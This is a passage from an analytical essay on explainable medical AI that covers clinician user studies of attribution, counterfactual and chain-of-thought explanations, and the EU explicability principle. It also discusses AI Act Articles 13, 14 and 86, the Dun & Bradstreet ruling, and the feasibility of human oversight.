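| Changes to the participant's list of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did best on every measure, which is some evidence against a proposal that relies so heavily on what-if questions. But the differences were modest, and nearly half of the participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, most of them in combinations that included counterfactuals. The participants also couldn't ask questions. The software chose which features to change and the clinicians looked at the result, so the study tested counterfactual explanations without the exchange between expert and model that Holzinger proposes.

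The study can't show an effect on decisions either. Participants listed the features they considered important but didn't diagnose or treat anyone. A clinician on the research team had checked that the cases looked realistic and high-risk, so none was a false alarm that an explanation could have exposed.

Cálem and colleagues found less favourable results for attribution in earlier studies. Users unfamiliar with machine learning often misunderstood attributions, and experts found heatmaps especially uninformative. The type of data may explain some of the difference, since Brown's participants saw familiar quantities such as heart rate rather than coloured pixels.

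Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations more directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and all the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The other three received text from GPT-4, a language model that was already old when the study came out. The first of these got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second got a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third got a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

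Radiologists who read the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis. This is the clearest evidence here that an explanation can improve medical decisions. Part of the advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for GPT-4's correctness. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, the advantage was no longer significant, but they point out that this also removed cases in which the model's help made a larger difference.

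Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses don't support their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time when it came with a chain of thought, and 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time when it came as a single diagnosis, depending on whether the brief explanation with it was correct. When the model listed five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice at least 63 percent of the time. These rates come from only a few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on four to seven of the 20. The radiologists could not question the model or change a finding to see whether its answer would change.

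In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical users rated computer-generated arguments about the causes of temporary loss of consciousness. Arguments based on attribution again received the best overall ratings. In follow-up interviews, users showed a general lack of trust because they didn't know how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were. A what-if interface could provide some of this information, for example by showing how little a measurement has to change before the diagnosis changes.

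### Whether a fluent answer reports how the prediction arose

Holzinger wants the interface to add short sentences. For the invented model, one might read, "If the nuclei measured 8 micrometres instead of 7, with 20 per field as before, the probability would rise from 38 to 50 percent." Software can fill in such a sentence directly from the calculation, so it is as accurate about the model as the calculation is. The pathologist can also see from it what stayed fixed.

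A language model can write more naturally and answer follow-up questions, but fluent text isn't evidence that it reports how the prediction was made. If the model describes the output of a separate classifier, it has only the information about that prediction that the software passes to it, and it may add a textbook reason that the classifier never used. If it makes the diagnosis itself, the steps it writes first can influence its answer, but the answer may also depend on something the text leaves out. Spitzer and colleagues found wrong diagnoses with correct explanations in the two formats without a chain of thought. Even when the explanation and the diagnosis agree, a medically correct argument may not be what produced the answer.

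*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in clinical reasoning, distinguishes faithful explanations from valid counterfactuals. An explanation is faithful if the clinical facts it cites actually support the model's current answer. A counterfactual is valid if the change the model identifies is realistic and would make a different answer more appropriate. The study tests whether models can produce valid counterfactuals, but doesn't score causal faithfulness. A model could therefore do well on the test by drawing on general medical knowledge and still give a misleading account of its own diagnosis.

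A pathologist who wants to know whether larger nuclei would change a language model's diagnosis should have the software increase the measurement and run the case again. If she only asks the model what it would have answered, its prediction may be wrong.

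## The European principle of explicability and the law that followed

Doctors may want a medical AI system explained so that they can check its results. In Europe, the ethical principle of *explicability* and a growing body of law provide further reasons to explain it. Explicability is one of four principles in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), along with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, wrote the guidelines and revised them after more than 500 comments on a draft.

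Under the principle of explicability, processes should be transparent, developers should say openly what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The expert group reasons that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

The words "as far as possible" matter for medicine because the group accepts that nobody can always explain why a model produced a particular output. For black boxes it suggests other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The group contrasts poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with systems that assess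 whether to release an offender on parole. Cancer diagnosis presumably belongs with the parole systems. Even so, a hospital could respect the principle while using a tissue classifier whose individual outputs nobody can explain, if it kept good records and let outsiders audit the system.

The expert group (AI HLEG) took the term "explicability" from AI4People, a project in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six earlier sets of AI principles with four long-standing principles of bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. These four covered most of the AI principles, but not the recurring demand to understand AI systems and hold someone responsible for them. They therefore added explicability, which combines *intelligibility* (how does the system work?) with *accountability* (who is responsible for the way it works?). In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*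 of December 2018, the expert group adopted all five principles and called explicability a precondition for informed consent. The final version does not include doing good as a separate principle.

Causability concerns only the intelligibility part of explicability. A pathologist may understand why a classifier labelled a slide malignant without knowing whether she, the hospital or the manufacturer would be accountable for a mistake.

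### From the principle to the interface

Holzinger and Müller's definition of causability does not depend on the European principle. In a 2023 pathology review, they and Plass and colleagues argue that an explanation interface must complement the technical methods, and that explainability and causability are crucial for complying with regulatory requirements. This claim is about regulation in medicine, not explicability in particular.

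The principle can still support their proposal. A developer who owes someone an explanation has hardly provided one by sending a heatmap that the recipient can't read. The developer therefore needs a measure of whether recipients understand and an interface that lets them ask again if they don't. The guidelines support the first step of this argument, since the expert group wants explanations adapted to the recipient's expertise.

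The later steps are less secure. Drug manufacturers in the EU already test package leaflets on patients, who have to find information and put it in their own words. Everyone then gets the same printed text, with no interface. The leaflet test checks what people have understood, whereas the System Causability Scale records how well they think they have understood. That makes the leaflet test the better model if a duty to explain calls for a measure.

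Holzinger and Müller want to help an expert, while the guidelines concern everyone a decision affects, including the patient. An explanation could help both if the doctor understands it and tells the patient what matters, but a high causability score from pathologists wouldn't show that any patient was better informed.

### Herzog's warning

Christian Herzog of the University of Lübeck argues in *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* that a hospital cannot satisfy the principle simply by choosing an interpretable model. Research on black boxes has produced attractive, partly standardised software for presenting explanations, but interpretable models have no comparable tools. A black box can therefore seem easier for users to understand, although an interpretable model provides richer information about how it produces its output. Herzog calls for research on tools that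 would make interpretable models explicable in practice.

This creates a problem for anyone who compares models by causability. Suppose a hospital shows doctors a black box with a polished viewer and an interpretable model as a page of coefficients. The black box may well score higher, but partly because of its better display. A fair comparison would need equally good interfaces for both. Herzog's point supports Holzinger and Müller's view that a model people can follow in principle may still need an interface. It also weakens the practical case for black boxes, since part of their advantage with users may disappear once interpretable models have good interfaces too.

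### Whether validation could replace explanation

The critics who compare a well-tested classifier with a drug would rely on clinical validation instead of explanations. Some ethicists add that preferring understandable but less accurate systems could harm patients. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, answers that explicable systems strengthen the other ethical principles. They help doctors and patients in direct contact and, over time, help medicine learn from practice. Pathologists might use a validated black box to detect a disease reliably for years without learning anything about the disease from it.

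Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025, object that many defences of explainability confuse using an unexplained model with letting it decide alone. A pathologist who gets a surprising result from an unexplained model can re-examine the slide, order another stain or ask a colleague, and the patient can seek a second opinion. Both can contest the diagnosis without knowing the model's reasons because they can get new evidence about the tissue. Someone refused credit by a scoring system usually has no such independent test.

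Validation is therefore a stronger alternative to explanation in diagnosis than in many other uses of AI, and the 2019 guidelines allow for it. It works less well when doctors can't check the answer in time, for example when a model predicts which ward patient will deteriorate tonight. An explanation might help in such cases if doctors can judge whether it makes sense.

Scott Robbins of Delft University of Technology rejects a general principle of explicability. He objects that it would needlessly burden low-risk uses, but the final guidelines avoid this by tying the degree of explicability to the consequences of error. He also argues that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, in which case they could program the rules directly and would not need machine learning. That conclusion doesn't follow for tissue images, because recognising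 a bad reason takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones. A pathologist knows that a scanner artefact is an unacceptable reason for a cancer diagnosis, but she could not write down rules that classify slides as well as a deep network.

### What the AI Act requires

Unlike the guidelines, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and its articles contain the enforceable duties. Its recitals, the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose, refer back to the guidelines. According to recital 27, as quoted by In Principle in *Human oversight of AI systems*, the guidelines' principles should be translated into the design and use of AI models "when possible".

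Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Most software that helps diagnose cancer would fall in the first group.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" mean that the Act does not require a post-hoc explanation from every system.

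While the Commission's proposal was still under discussion, Grady (2022) objected in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability in the AI Act* that it neither defined "interpret" nor specified how a provider could demonstrate compliance. The adopted article lists the contents of the instructions in more detail but still doesn't define the term. A pathologist who knows that a score of 0.9 means "probably malignant" and how often such scores are wrong can interpret the output in one sense, but she still can't tell which feature of the tissue produced it.

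Article 14 comes closest to what Holzinger and Müller want. Providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require what-if questions or a causability score, but a manufacturer could use tests with pathologists as evidence that its interface enables them to interpret results and catch errors.

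The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets a person affected by certain AI-based decisions obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, apart from one category, and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital could probably meet this requirement without explaining how the model computed its score.

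The restriction to Annex III has an odd result for medicine. A patient whom a triage system ranks too low may have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but a patient whose cancer diagnosis relied on a tissue classifier generally doesn't, because that classifier is high-risk through Annex I. The third paragraph of the European Union's *Article 86* (2024) also limits the article to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

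The EU changed the Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products that get the later of the two new dates.

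| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer, such as a hospital | Annex III: 2 December 2027; Annex I products: 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the provider | The people who oversee the system | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by the decision | 2 August 2026, with the difficulty described below |
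| Data protection regulation, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation responsible for the data | Person whose data it processes | 25 May 2018 |

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 remains unchanged. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

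The delay also gives Europe's standards bodies more time. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers who follow the published standards will benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities will assume their systems comply unless something shows otherwise. One draft standard, EN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to VDE, a German technical association, it will include guidance on building oversight into a system and on the competence of the people who oversee it. If the drafters included a test of understanding, that test could acquire legal weight.

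### The Court of Justice on different data and different results

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court interpreted these words in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

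The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, that information showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

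The Court of Justice held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court instead suggests something like a what-if answer. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU says it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The customer might learn, for instance, that a different address would have been enough for approval. The Court offers this as one suitable way to explain a decision and does not give people a right to a counterfactual, let alone an interface where they can try out changes themselves.

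The ruling supports Holzinger and Müller on one point, since it judges an explanation by whether its recipient can understand it. It also goes further than causability by requiring the company to describe what it actually did. An explanation that misdescribes the model could still get a high causability score. The statement about equal weighting shows why both conditions matter, because it was short and clear but didn't enable the customer to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

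Manufacturers of medical AI may be reluctant to disclose how a model works. The Court held that a company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The ruling has limited reach in diagnosis, however, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A pathologist who examines the slide and reaches her own conclusion makes a human decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it. That reasoning might also cover a hospital whose staff nearly always followed a model's risk score, but this is uncertain because credit scoring differs greatly from medicine.

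### Is oversight still possible?

Article 14 depends on people who can oversee a system effectively, which takes more than understanding it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions: enough power to influence the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation interface can improve access to the facts, but it does little to help a pathologist who understands that the output is wrong but is too tired to object, or whose hospital expects her to accept it.

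Researchers at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed how to avoid situations in which accepting an AI's suggestion takes much less effort than raising a well-founded objection. The centre reports that there is still no consistent understanding across disciplines of how to implement or evaluate human oversight. A what-if interface could make an objection easier to support, but using it takes time, which a pathologist may not have if the laboratory introduced AI to get through more slides per day.

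Holzinger and Müller have since become more doubtful about oversight. In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) treat the feasibility of meaningful oversight as an open question, particularly in high-stakes fields such as biotechnology. They call responsible use a formidable challenge as systems become more complex, opaque and autonomous. Autonomy was hardly an issue for the 2021 proposal. A pathologist can question a classifier about one slide before she signs the report, but a system that carries out many steps by itself may act on an error before she knows to ask about it.
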